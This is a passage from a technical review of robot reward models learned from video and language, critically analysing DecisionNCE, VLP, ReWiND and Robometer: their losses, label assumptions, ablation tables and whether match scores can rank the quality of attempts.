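e / (e + 1,023 × e^−1) = 0.007

With the potential-based reward, whose scores run from −2 to 2, the matched segment's probability in the loss can't exceed about 0.05, even if the encoders rank all the segments perfectly.

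Contrastive methods usually solve this by dividing every score by a small number, called the temperature, before taking the exponential. With a temperature of 0.1, the scores in the example would become 6, 1 and −2, and the matched segment's share would rise from 0.49 to 0.99. *Contrastive learning* describes a temperature that the model learns during training along with its other parameters.

Li and colleagues include no temperature in their algorithm and list none among their training settings. Their official code, public on the GitHub account 2toinf, would show whether the trained models used one. The answer matters for reproducing the results because the temperature affects more than the size of the loss.

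The encoders would still learn despite the low ceiling, since the loss falls whenever a matched score goes up or a rival's score goes down, but the ceiling would change which rivals they learn most from. The push against a rival is proportional to the exponential of its score. With the transition-direction reward and no temperature, the push against the highest-scoring rival is at most e² (about 7.4) times the push against the lowest-scoring one. A temperature of 0.1 raises that limit to e^20 (nearly 500 million), so training would concentrate almost entirely on the rivals that most resemble a match. This is useful when such a rival is a video of someone closing the microwave, but harmful when it is a false negative, such as a video of someone opening the microwave that has a slightly different caption.

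### Imitation with frozen encoders

Li and colleagues pretrained the encoders on EPIC-KITCHENS-100 and then tested whether the embeddings help a robot learn by imitation. They froze the encoders and trained a small network, with two layers of 256 units, to predict the demonstrated actions from the robot's joint positions and the embeddings of the camera images and the instruction.

The tests on a real robot used a WidowX arm and nine tasks, including placing a toy duck in a pot, folding a cloth, and opening and closing a microwave. Each task had about 100 demonstrations. The arm and the objects started in random positions, among unrelated objects of various shapes and colours. For each encoder, three policies were trained from different random seeds, and each policy had ten attempts per task. DecisionNCE had the highest success rate on almost all the tasks, and LIV and R3M were the best of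 the other encoders.

In FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen with a Franka robot arm, the policies had far less data to learn from, with only one, three or five demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as sliding a cabinet open or turning on a stove. DecisionNCE again had the highest success rate at each number of demonstrations. The success rates are somewhat inflated for every method, because Li and colleagues tested each policy ten times during training, with 25 attempts each time, and reported the best result, as earlier work had done. On the real robot, where tests take much longer, they tested only the final policy.

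These experiments show that the embeddings contain information useful for control. They don't test the match score, the number the model assigns to a segment given an instruction, because an imitating policy copies the demonstrator's actions and never receives a reward.

It is also hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the loss, because most of the baselines differ in other ways too. The fairest comparison is with LIV, which also started from CLIP and trained on EPIC-KITCHENS videos. R3M trained on different videos and kept its sentence encoder frozen. CLIP was not trained on video. VIP had no language component, so Li and colleagues paired it with a separate sentence encoder whose embeddings were unrelated to its image embeddings. RT-1 was a large robot policy that needed more demonstrations than Li and colleagues had.

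In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) compared recent reward models after giving them all the same underlying network and training data. On Meta-World tasks, they measured how well each model agreed with the true reward and with an expert's progress. A plain triplet loss, which requires only that a better match score higher than a worse one by a set margin, did better than the more elaborate recent methods. Roy and colleagues conclude that much of the reported improvement could come from differences in data and network design rather than the loss.

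### Planning with the score

One experiment did use the score as a reward. A planner in FrankaKitchen tried out many possible sequences of actions in the simulator, computed the rewards that each would earn, and shifted its next proposals towards the better ones. Nobody trained the models further on images from this simulator, so all of them had to judge a robot arm in a simulated kitchen with what they had learned elsewhere. The average success rates were:

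| Source of the reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.016 |
| R3M | 0.036 |
| LIV | 0.054 |
| DecisionNCE, potential-based | 0.101 |
| DecisionNCE, transition-direction | 0.122 |

The better version of DecisionNCE succeeded in about one of every eight attempts, which was more than double LIV's success rate and over seven times CLIP's.

The planner could also run the simulator itself, so it didn't have to predict what an action would do. It began its search from a fixed sequence of actions, taken from an expert demonstration, that brought the gripper close to the right object without completing the task. The robot then only had to pull the door or turn the knob, but the reward usually failed to guide it through even that.

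A low success rate could come from a poor reward or a poor search. Li and colleagues compare only learned rewards, so the experiment can't show which is responsible. The change of setting probably also matters. LOReL's planner did much better on its own simulated tasks, but its classifier was trained on simulated robot episodes, whereas DecisionNCE was trained only on videos of human hands.

Li and colleagues computed the planning reward with the potential-based formula for both versions, so the 0.122 comes from encoders that learned from the direction of change but scored single images by their similarity to the instruction. They argue that learning the right direction also places the individual images correctly. This result supports that argument, but it does not test the transition-direction formula as a reward.

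Li and colleagues also plotted how the similarity changes over individual videos. For kitchen videos under their own captions, it mostly rises. Under the opposite instruction, such as "close" for a video of something opening, it tends to fall, and under an unrelated one it shows no clear trend. The model also produced sensible curves for many recordings in BridgeData V2, a collection of robot videos with different scenes, camera positions and arms. These plots are examples, without a count of how often the curve moves in the expected direction.

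For a robot video with an instruction to topple an object, the curve did not follow the progress of the task. Li and colleagues explain that toppling does not occur in the kitchen data, and that unfamiliar actions are harder for the model than unfamiliar objects. The model handles a new object well when the action is familiar, such as picking up, putting down or opening. Part of the problem is that a large share of the captions are simple sentences about putting, taking, opening, closing or moving something. Other curves went wrong even though the instructions used familiar words, as when a drying rack moved in an unusual direction on the screen, or when turning an appliance off looked almost the same as turning it on.

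### What later work kept

These results date from 2024 and used an image encoder that was already small for the time. The same group soon reused the encoders in *Robo-MUTUAL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a project on robots that can take their goal as either a sentence or an image, without needing training data that contain both. According to the code release, AIR-DI's *Robo-MUTUAL* (2025), they first retrained DecisionNCE on much broader data, adding two large robot datasets, Open X-Embodiment and DROID, to the kitchen videos. The broader data address the narrowness behind the toppling failure, although the retraining was meant to supply a shared space for images and sentences, not a reward.

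*DAIL* (2025) also contrasts matched and mismatched pairs, but it encodes the whole trajectory, including the robot's actions, instead of reducing it to two images. A sequence model condenses the trajectory into a single embedding. The mismatched examples are instructions drawn at random from the dataset, so the model learns to identify which instruction suits a given trajectory, as in the second term of the DecisionNCE loss. Reading every step preserves what happens in the middle of a segment, but it takes more computation and requires recorded actions, which kitchen videos lack.

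Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict preferences between trajectories directly, instead of relying on similarity between embeddings. They report better results than with rewards from R3M, VIP, LIV and CLIP, and say this is because those methods do not learn how rewards compare with one another. Their list does not include DecisionNCE, which does learn from such comparisons.

More recent reward models are large vision-language models that grade videos of attempts. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced one with 8 billion parameters. On its own benchmark, which uses a five-point scale of progress, this model was off by 0.67 points on average, slightly less than GPT-5 mini at 0.69 and clearly less than GPT-5 at 0.81. Unlike a score learned from comparisons, a grade on a fixed scale can show that a task is complete. But size alone does not make the grades reliable. *RoboReward* describes a test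 in which a robot collapsed next to a drawer without opening it, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, graded the attempt 5 out of 5.

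## Rankings within a task, rankings between tasks, and ties

DecisionNCE cannot learn which of two videos with the same caption shows the better attempt. VLP (Liu et al., EMNLP 2025) adds labels for that comparison, as well as ties for pairs of videos that should score equally under an instruction.

### Three kinds of label

Suppose the data contain videos of a robot arm opening a drawer and videos of it pressing a button. VLP forms three kinds of preference label from them:

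| Kind of label | Videos compared | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a task | Two drawer videos | "open the drawer" | The better attempt wins |
| Tie | The same two drawer videos | "press the button" | Equal |
| Between tasks | A drawer video and a button video | "open the drawer" | The drawer video wins |

Liu and colleagues call these intra-task, inter-language and inter-video preferences. Every label, even an inter-language one, compares two videos under one instruction, so the Bradley–Terry loss applies to all of them.

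Let A₁ and A₂ be two videos of one task, with instruction a, and let B be a video of another task, with instruction b. If L is the cross-entropy loss for one comparison and its label, the training loss is

loss = L(A₁, A₂ | a) + 0.1 · L(A₁, A₂ | b) + 0.5 · L(A₁, B | a) + 0.5 · L(A₂, B | a)

The first term ranks two attempts at the same task, the second represents the tie, and the last two rank each attempt above the video of the other task.

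For example, suppose that under "open the drawer" a good drawer video scores 2, a poor one 0.5 and a button video −1. The within-task loss is then 0.20, and the two between-task losses are 0.05 and 0.20. If the drawer videos score 0 and 0.4 under "press the button", the tie loss is 0.71. The total loss is 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.71 + 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.20), or about 0.40. The tie loss has a minimum of −log ½, or about 0.693, when the two scores are equal.

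The tie discourages the model from rewarding smooth, purposeful movement regardless of the instruction. Under "press the button", a smooth reach for the drawer handle should not score higher than a clumsy one. DecisionNCE has no such term. Its loss pushes the scores of both drawer videos below that of the button video under this instruction, but doesn't specify how the two drawer videos should compare with each other.

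The model uses more of each video than DecisionNCE does. It passes eight evenly spaced frames through CLIP's image encoder and the instruction through CLIP's text encoder, keeping both encoders frozen. A small transformer then lets parts of the images and words of the instruction influence each other's representations, and a final network turns the result into one score for the whole video. This score can exceed 1 because it isn't a cosine similarity. Training takes about six hours on a single consumer graphics card.

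### Where the within-task rankings come from

Only the ties and the between-task rankings come from matching videos with instructions. The within-task rankings come from how Liu and colleagues made the videos. For each of the 50 Meta-World tasks, they recorded 32 trajectories at each of three levels, for a total of 4,800:

- Expert: a scripted program solves the task, with a little random noise added to its actions.
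- Medium: the same program runs with more noise and stops halfway. In the drawer task, the gripper reaches the handle but does not pull it. A signal from the simulator shows when the gripper is near the object.
- Random: the arm makes random movements.

Within a task, expert videos rank above medium ones, and medium videos rank above random ones. These labels can be assigned without watching the videos, but someone had to write a program that solves each task, and the simulator had to report the program's progress. In the abstract of the February 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues described the preferences as available "without human annotations". The published abstract drops that phrase and says, more fairly, that the method replaces repeated annotation for each task with a single round of data collection for each domain. A collection such as EPIC-KITCHENS has no random or deliberately half-finished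 attempts, so its captions alone could not supply the within-task labels.

The instructions in this dataset also name the task the scene was set up for, rather than describing what the arm does, as a caption would. A random trajectory recorded in the drawer scene has the instruction "open the drawer", although the drawer usually stays shut. The pairing premise therefore fails for most of the random videos, and for the medium ones too, since they stop before the task is done.

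### Two assumptions that can fail

Liu and colleagues state that even a random trajectory from the instructed task is preferred to an expert trajectory from any other task. For example, the instruction might be "open the drawer", with one trajectory showing an arm waving near a closed drawer and the other showing an arm expertly pressing a button in a scene with no drawer. Neither arm opens a drawer, so the accurate label would be a tie, but VLP's label ranks the waving arm higher because it is in the right scene. Training on such labels can teach the model to detect a drawer, which is useful but does not show whether the drawer was opened.

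Some between-task labels are backwards. The task list on Liu and colleagues' project page includes pressing a button from above both with and without a wall in the way. Under the instruction "press the button from above", an expert video from the scene with the wall shows the instruction being carried out, and a random video from the scene without the wall usually does not. The between-task label still ranks the random video higher. Four other tasks in the list also have a version with a wall.

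The tie assumption fails for the same pair of tasks. Under the instruction "press the button from above", an expert video and a random video from the walled scene count as equally good, although only the expert presses the button.

Ties can also be wrong when the other task covers only part of the instruction. In one Meta-World task, the arm pushes a puck to a target, and in another it picks a puck up and places it at a target. When the instruction is to pick up the puck, VLP labels an expert push and a random pushing attempt as a tie. But the expert push brings the gripper to the puck, which is about as far as a medium trajectory gets in the pick-and-place task. VLP ranks that much progress above random movement when the video shows the instructed task. By that standard, the expert push has completed half of the instructed task and should rank above the random attempt.

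How often this happens depends on how the tasks overlap. If the method draws the other task uniformly from the 44 remaining training tasks, a task with one near-duplicate is paired with it about once in 44 draws. Most pairs of Meta-World tasks involve different objects, so the ties are usually reasonable, and their weight of 0.1 limits the harm from wrong ones.

### What each kind of label contributes

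Liu and colleagues trained versions of the model with different weights and tested them on tasks left out of training. The last row shows the weights they used elsewhere:

| Tie weight | Between-task weight | Within-task accuracy | Between-task accuracy | Tie loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 95.4% | 74.1% | 0.728 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85.8% | 74.7% | 0.702 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 96.2% | 63.0% | 0.775 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.699 |
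| 0.1 | 0.5 | 97.4% | 91.7% | 0.705 |

Without between-task labels (third row), the model is right about which task a video belongs to only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and colleagues say that it then "degenerates into a vanilla preference model without language as conditions". But it still ranks two attempts at the same task correctly 96.2% of the time, only 1.2 percentage points below the full model. The within-task accuracy therefore comes mostly from the expert, medium and random labels, and little of it from the between-task rankings.

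A model could plausibly rank attempts at an unfamiliar task without understanding the instruction. Scripted movements go straight to an object and move it, while random ones wander, and this difference looks similar in many scenes.

The second row shows what happens when ties count for too much. The training data contain the same two drawer videos ranked under one instruction and tied under another. A model that ignored the words would have to use the same score gap for both. With tie weight λ, the loss is lowest when such a model gives the better video a probability of

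(1 + λ/2) / (1 + λ)

This is 0.95 for a weight of 0.1, but only 0.83 for a weight of 0.5. The order would still be right, but the margin would be smaller, so errors on a new task could more easily reverse the order. This conflict would not arise if the model had fully learned to use the instruction. The drop to 85.8% therefore suggests that the model separates the instructions imperfectly.

It is less clear why between-task accuracy falls to about 74% both when the ties are removed and when their weight is raised. The table doesn't show variation between training runs, so some of these differences may be chance. Doubling the between-task weight to 1.0 also beats the chosen setting on between-task accuracy and tie loss. The chosen setting is best only on accuracy for within-task labels, which are the kind the policies need.

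### Policies trained on VLP labels

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the model on 45 Meta-World tasks and held out five: pressing a button, opening a window, and closing a door, a drawer and a faucet. Most of the objects in the held-out tasks also appeared in the training tasks, which included opening the door, the drawer and the faucet, closing the window, and pressing a button in several other ways.

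The model labelled 100 pairs of segments for each held-out task. To choose the pairs, Liu and colleagues divided the trajectories into two clusters and drew one segment from each. This probably makes the pairs easier to rank, since segments from different clusters tend to look different. On average, 97.4% of the labels agreed with scripted labels based on the simulator's true reward. Agreement was 97.0% on the five tasks that Meta-World's designers set aside for testing and 97.9% on three tasks from ManiSkill2, another simulated benchmark.

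Three algorithms then learned policies from the labels and a fixed set of recordings, without making new attempts. P-IQL fits a reward to the labels and trains a policy on it. IPL skips the reward and fits its estimates of the return after each action. CPL, from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, trains the policy on the preferences directly. The average success rates over the five tasks were:

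| Algorithm | Scripted labels | VLP labels |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| IPL | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| CPL | 78.0% | 83.8% |

Surprisingly, the learned labels did better than labels from the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward may not accurately represent the goal of the button, drawer and window tasks, while VLP's labels directly reflect how well the video follows the instruction.

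The results for individual tasks show how little data this explanation rests on. For P-IQL they were:

| Task | VLP labels that differ from scripted ones, out of 100 | Success with scripted labels | Success with VLP labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 7 | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Close drawer | 4 | 49.3% | 64.9% |
| Open window | 2 | 62.4% | 69.7% |
| Close door | 0 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Close faucet | 0 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

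The two sets of labels were identical on two tasks, so the results were too. All of the average gain comes from the other three tasks, where the labels differ on 13 pairs in total.

For the button task, the suggested explanation has some support. VLP's labels agreed with the expert, medium and random levels on 99% of pairs, but with the true reward on only 93%. The reward and the levels must therefore disagree on at least six pairs, and VLP's labels mostly matched the levels on those. For the drawer task, VLP's labels agreed with the levels and with the reward equally often, on 96% of pairs, yet success with P-IQL rose by more than 15 points. IPL did slightly worse on the same task with VLP's labels, at 63.2% against 64.3%.

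Better labels may not explain the better policies in this experiment. Liu and colleagues also trained P-IQL on labels derived from other models' scores. On the faucet task, CLIP's labels were right only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, but the resulting policy succeeded 60.2% of the time. A policy trained on entirely correct labels succeeded 51.1% of the time. On the drawer task, the highest success rate in the comparison, 73.0%, came from training on labels from RoboCLIP, which scores a whole video against a description. Those labels were right 43% of the time. If wrong labels can lead to better policies than right ones, a higher success rate is weak evidence that VLP's labels improve on the true reward. Poor labels may still produce good policies because the recordings contain enough successful behaviour to learn from.

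The baselines also vary a lot between papers. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for transferring preferences from one task to another, reports 91.6% success for IPL on the window task with 100 scripted labels. The corresponding figure in the VLP experiments is 54.1%, although both papers have the same first author. The recordings and training settings may differ, but the 37.5-point gap is much larger than any gain attributed to VLP's labels.

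The label accuracies are stronger evidence for VLP than the success rates are. Averaged over the five tasks, VLP's labels were right 97.4% of the time, R3M's 85.0%, VIP's 66.8%, LIV's 62.2% and CLIP's 57.4%. But VLP had trained on videos from the same simulator, with the same kinds of scripted and random movement, while the others had learned from human videos or internet images. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of VLP's advantage comes from the three kinds of label.

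### Changing the words

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model copes with instructions worded in new ways. They replaced the original instructions with short phrases such as "close door", with longer descriptions, and with instructions that gave the object's colour correctly or incorrectly:

| Instruction | Within-task accuracy | Between-task accuracy | Tie loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording as in training | 97.4% | 91.7% | 0.705 |
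| Short phrase | 95.8% | 90.5% | 0.704 |
| Longer description | 97.0% | 91.9% | 0.704 |
| Correct colour | 97.0% | 91.9% | 0.705 |
| Wrong colour | 97.0% | 91.8% | 0.705 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with short phrases to missing information about how to complete the task. But the drop is small, from 97.4% to 95.8%, or eight pairs out of 500 if the test used the same 100 pairs for each of the five tasks. "Close door" also names both the object and the action, so the phrase's unfamiliar style may explain the drop as much as its lack of detail.

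Calling a red button green made no difference to within-task accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe the colour results as strong generalization, but the same thing would happen if the model ignored colour completely. Ignoring a wrong colour does no harm when the scene contains only one button, and may even be what the user wants, but it would be a serious fault if a red and a green button were side by side. A scene like that would show whether the model uses colour words, but the test didn't include one. In their appendix, they describe the wrong colours as a check of robustness to errors in the instruction, which fits the results better.

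Within-task accuracy is a weak test of language understanding, because the model trained without between-task labels scored 96.2% on it. Between-task accuracy depends more on the words, but a model can often choose correctly just by recognizing the object. A model that connects "drawer" with pictures of drawers can prefer a drawer video to a button video without knowing whether the instruction said to open or close it. Swapping "open" for "close" would be a more demanding test than changing the colour.

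The tie losses in the table are close to the floor of 0.693, but the scores of tied videos may still be about two-thirds as far apart as those of ranked ones. A model would get a loss of 0.705 if it gave one video in every tied pair a 58% chance of winning instead of 50%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.31. Liu and colleagues report an average loss of 0.555 for the original wording. If this is the plain mean over the three kinds of label, the two ranked kinds have an average loss of 0.48, which is equivalent to a 62% chance for the right video and a gap of about 0.49.

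A low tie loss is also weak evidence by itself that a model is good, because a model that gave every video the same score would reach the floor exactly and be useless for ranking.

### The score and negative regret

Liu and colleagues wrote in their preprint that their analysis shows the learned score resembles "the negative regret of the segment under mild conditions". The preprint contains no such analysis and does not name the conditions, and the published version omits the sentence. But the idea is precise enough to work out what conditions it would need.

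Regret measures how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions (2022)* explains. Write V*(s) for the return that the best policy can expect from state s, and Q*(s, a) for the expected return if the robot first takes action a and then follows the best policy. The difference is what the action cost. With the discount factor γ, the regret of a segment is

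regret = Σ γᵗ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Hejna and colleagues give an example in which two segments have equal reward but different regret. A robot receives a reward only when it reaches a goal. Two segments that stop short of the goal therefore have the same total reward, even if the robot moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. The segment in which it moves towards the goal has lower regret, and a person would probably prefer it.

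They also prove that their own method recovers the best policy if the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are negative regrets, the number of preferences is unlimited, and the learned policy is flexible enough to represent that policy. Their method computes the score from the policy's own action probabilities, which must add up to 1, so no arbitrary constant remains. VLP's score has no such restriction, so even under these conditions it could match negative regret only up to a constant for each instruction.

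VLP's labels do not meet the first condition. They always rank an expert video above a medium one, however small the difference in regret, so nothing makes the size of the score gap reflect the size of the regret. The order can also be wrong. A trajectory that follows the best policy but stops halfway contains no mistakes, so it has zero regret, just like a perfect complete trajectory. The medium videos have higher regret than the expert ones only because their actions are noisier, but their label depends on where they stop.

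The between-task labels conflict with regret more directly. Suppose the reward for "open the drawer" comes only from a drawer opening. In a scene with no drawer, no action can gain or lose reward, so every video from that scene has zero regret. A random video from the drawer scene has positive regret, because the arm misses or delays a chance to open the drawer. Negative regret would therefore rank the button video above the random drawer video, but VLP's label ranks it below. At most, the score could resemble negative regret among attempts at the same task.

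## Doing the right task versus doing it well

VLP could rank two attempts at the same task because its training videos came with scripted quality levels. DecisionNCE has only captions, so it depends on the competence premise. Li and colleagues state this premise in a figure caption, where they call a segment "near-optimal for its associated language instruction". But a short calculation shows that even if the premise holds, the inferred labels are not enough to teach a model to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

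### What a perfectly trained score measures

Suppose training reaches its optimum, with unlimited data and a network that can represent any score. Each comparison starts with an instruction l. The winner is a random trajectory from those recorded under l, and the loser is a random trajectory from the whole dataset. We write p(A | l) for trajectory A's share of the recordings under l, and p(A) for its share of the whole dataset.

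Trajectories A and B can meet in a comparison in two ways. A is the winner and B the loser with probability p(A | l) p(B), and the roles are reversed with probability p(B | l) p(A). Among all comparisons of these two, the fraction that A wins is therefore

p(A | l) p(B) / [p(A | l) p(B) + p(B | l) p(A)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(A) p(B) gives

P(A beats B) = m(A) / [m(A) + m(B)], where m(A) = p(A | l) / p(A)

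This is the Bradley–Terry formula with m(A) as the strength of A. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these fractions. A score is the logarithm of a strength, so the best possible score is

score(A, l) = log p(A | l) − log p(A) + c(l)

where c(l) is the arbitrary constant for each instruction. Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result, which applies to comparisons of any kind. If the winner and the loser come from independent draws, Bradley–Terry training recovers the log probability of an item among the winners minus its log probability among the losers.

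A contrastive loss with a thousand negative examples leads to the same score. So does the second term of the DecisionNCE loss, which compares instructions for one segment. Together, the two terms determine the score up to a single constant shared by all instructions. A real DecisionNCE model can't reach this optimum, because it receives only two images per segment and its scores are bounded, but training still pushes it towards this score.

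Bayes' rule gives another way to read the ratio:

p(A | l) / p(A) = p(l | A) / p(l)

The right-hand side is how much more likely the caption becomes once the video is known. The match score therefore measures how distinctive a trajectory is of an instruction. It has no term for how well the trajectory carries out the instruction.

### A clumsy opening and a clean one

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 videos, of which 500 have the caption "open drawer". In 450 of these the person fumbles with the handle, and in 50 the drawer opens in one clean pull. Neither motion occurs under any other caption. Treating each motion as one kind of trajectory gives these ratios:

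| | Share of "open drawer" videos | Share of all videos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy opening | 90% | 4.5% | 20 |
| Clean opening | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |

With the constant set to zero, both motions score log 20, or about 3.0, so the score cannot rank them. The scores stay the same if the numbers are reversed, with 450 clean videos and 50 clumsy ones, because any motion that occurs under only one instruction has a ratio of 1 divided by that instruction's share of the data, here 1/0.05, or 20. Better demonstrations therefore don't make better behaviour score higher.

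If all 500 people open the drawer cleanly, the competence premise holds perfectly, but the ratio for a clumsy opening is zero divided by zero. The network will still score a video of a clumsy opening, and that score depends on how it generalizes from the clean ones. This matters because a robot that is still learning makes mostly clumsy attempts.

The model can also rank the two openings in the wrong order. Suppose another 150 segments show only a clean opening but are captioned "take spoon", because the cook had to open the drawer to reach the spoons. Clean openings then make up 2% of the data, and their ratio falls to 0.10/0.02 = 5. The clumsy opening's ratio stays at 20, so the model predicts that it is preferred to the clean one 80% of the time.

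The score does penalize some failures. An arm that hovers over the table might appear equally often under every instruction, which would give it a ratio of 1 and a score of 0, well below the 3.0 for either way of opening the drawer. A match score misses the attempts that are recognizably the right task but poorly done.

Excluding other "open drawer" videos from the negative examples doesn't solve this problem, because it changes the scores but not their order. The more common a trajectory is under the instruction relative to the whole dataset, the more common it is relative to other instructions.

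### The drying rack

A behaviour can be distinctive of an instruction in one dataset without being part of the task. This may be why DecisionNCE's score followed the wrong trend on the robot video with the instruction "move drying rack out of sink".

Li and colleagues trace the error to the EPIC-KITCHENS videos used for training. In most of the videos where someone moves an object, it ends up further from the centre of the picture, but the robot video showed the opposite. They blame the dataset's imprecise captions for leaving the model with what they call a "dataset-specific task bias".

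The formula for the optimum explains how this can happen. If objects leave the centre of the picture much more often under "move" captions than in the rest of the data, this movement has a high ratio and therefore a high score. Training does not teach the model to separate this movement from the intended result if the two usually occur together. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single video, and Li and colleagues did not test it, for example by cropping the video so that the rack moved away from the centre.

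Videos in which objects move in other directions would correct this error, but more kitchen videos of the same kind would not, since they would contain the same pattern.

### Turning a success into a failure

A model can learn quality from comparisons if the losers are worse attempts at the same task. Pukdee and colleagues note that whoever collects the data can often control where the winners and losers come from. Suppose clean openings make up 90% of the winners and 10% of the losers, and clumsy openings make up the rest. The optimal score is then log 9 (about 2.2) for clean openings and −log 9 (about −2.2) for clumsy ones, so the clean openings correctly rank higher. Such losers are hard to find because most demonstration datasets contain only successes.

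*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) creates examples of failure from successful videos. Its reward model takes an instruction and the frames so far, and predicts how much of the task is complete on a scale from 0 to 1. The target at frame t is t/T if the video has T frames and matches the instruction, and 0 at every frame if the video shows something else.

They worried that a model trained only on successes would also give high rewards to a robot's failures. Their solution, called video rewinding, works as follows:

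1. Stop a successful video at a random frame.
2. Play a random number of the preceding frames backwards.
3. Train the model to predict falling progress during the reversed part.

If a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup plays to frame 6 and then shows frames 5, 4 and 3, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The robot appears to grasp the cup and then drop it. LOReL had already used whole episodes in reverse order as failures. Rewinding instead puts the setback partway through an attempt, where robots often make mistakes.

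To test the reward model, Zhang and colleagues trained it on 20 Meta-World tasks, with five demonstrations each, plus a selection of videos from Open X-Embodiment. For each of 17 other tasks, they collected two failures, two near-successes and two successes from policies at different stages of training. They scored how well the rewards ranked these three levels, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the correct order. The average was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. Removing the extra instructions written by a language model also lowered the average, to 0.62.

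Following the progress of a successful video is a different ability from recognizing an unsuccessful one. Another reward model in the comparison, Video-Language Critic, had learned to give later frames of a video higher scores. On successful videos of the new tasks, its scores rose fairly reliably with time (rank correlation 0.62). But their correlation with the three levels of success was −0.18, so the model tended slightly to rank worse attempts above better ones.

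Zhang and colleagues also used the reward to train a two-armed robot on five tasks, including folding a towel and opening a trash bin. After an hour of practice per task, average success rose from 12% to 68%, compared with 8% to 10% using Video-Language Critic's reward. A person supervising the robot signalled each success, which added a bonus to the reward. In simulation, policies that received only this bonus hardly ever succeeded, while those that also received the learned reward reached 79%.

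### Robometer's three kinds of pair

Robometer, the model that Liang and colleagues trained on more than a million trajectories, combines rewinding and instruction matching with recordings of real failures. It is the main attempt to supply the information about quality that instruction matching lacks. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and learns to choose the better of two videos for an instruction. The training pairs are of three kinds:

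| Videos compared | Winner | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Two different tasks | The video recorded under the chosen instruction | Instruction matching |
| Two attempts at one task | The success, or the attempt with the higher partial score | Quality labels stored with the data |
| One video played forward and rewound | The forward version | How the pair was made |

In half of the different-task pairs, both videos come from the same source dataset, which discourages the model from choosing a winner by how the laboratory looks. Every video has eight frames, so the model cannot choose by length either.

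The training loss is the sum of three parts:

- The preference loss is the cross-entropy for choosing the winner.
- The progress loss covers each frame of the first video, with the same kinds of target as in ReWiND. Failed attempts usually have no progress target, because nobody recorded how far they got.
- The success loss trains the model to say whether the task is finished at a given frame.

A robot later receives the predicted progress as its reward, and this prediction needs only one video. The comparisons still affect the reward because the same network makes all three predictions. The model can therefore learn from a failed attempt even when the attempt's exact progress is unknown.

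Robometer's network processes both videos together before choosing between them, whereas DecisionNCE scores each video separately and compares the scores. The formula for the optimal match score therefore doesn't apply directly to Robometer, but Robometer's different-task pairs have the same gap, since none of them shows which of two drawer openings is better. When Liang and colleagues tried the usual Bradley–Terry loss instead of joint processing, the model became much worse at ranking attempts in new scenes.

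The quality labels come from collections that include failures, which contain about 140,000 of the trajectories, or 13%. In one of these collections, RoboArena, people ran robot policies and scored each attempt for partial success. Almost three quarters of the 140,000 are simulated, including failures that Liang and colleagues made by adding random noise to the actions in LIBERO demonstrations. They collected no new human comparisons for training, but they relied on failures that other people had recorded and labelled.

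### What each kind of pair contributes

Liang and colleagues tested the model on videos from six new scenes at three universities, with failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same tasks. They scored the model's ranking with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82%.

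They also trained smaller-scale versions on LIBERO tasks only and tested them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 other simulated tasks. The results for both tests were:

| Training signal | Rank correlation, new scenes | Rank correlation, LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Preferences added | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Failed attempts added as well | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The model trained only on progress labels ranked attempts poorly, even though it tracked progress in successful videos almost perfectly. In the new scenes, its predictions on these videos had a correlation of 0.93 with time, about the same as the full model's. Like Video-Language Critic, it had learned how a successful attempt unfolds but not how to recognize a failure.

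Failed attempts helped more on LIBERO-90 than in the new scenes. One likely reason is that the LIBERO failures in both training and testing came from adding random noise to recorded demonstrations, and a model can learn to recognize that kind of failure. The gain from 0.54 to 0.64 better indicates how much failure data help when the robot and the mistakes are new.

The step from 0.31 to 0.54 is not a measurement of instruction matching. The preferences at this stage come from both different-task pairs and rewound videos. An ablation in the appendix separates them by leaving out one kind of pair at a time:

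| Pairs used in training | Rank correlation, new scenes | Rank correlation, LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.643 | 0.919 |
| Without different-task pairs | 0.560 | 0.903 |
| Without pairs of different quality | 0.585 | 0.890 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.480 | 0.815 |

Rewinding matters most in both tests. Leaving out the different-task pairs lowers the score by 0.083 in the new scenes and by only 0.016 on LIBERO-90. These drops are the closest available estimate of how much instruction matching helps rank attempts at one task, but they don't isolate that effect, because each different-task pair also supplies progress targets of 0 for a video of the wrong task.

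Different-task pairs contain no information about which attempt at a task is better, but they can still help because some failures are failures to do the right task. A robot that picks up the wrong cup has behaved like a robot with a different instruction, and a model trained on mismatches can give it a low score. The new scenes may contain more such mistakes than LIBERO-90, where noise in the arm's movements caused the failures. Liang and colleagues don't break the results down by type of failure. The table also gives no variation between training runs, so the small difference between 0.560 and 0.585 may not mean much.

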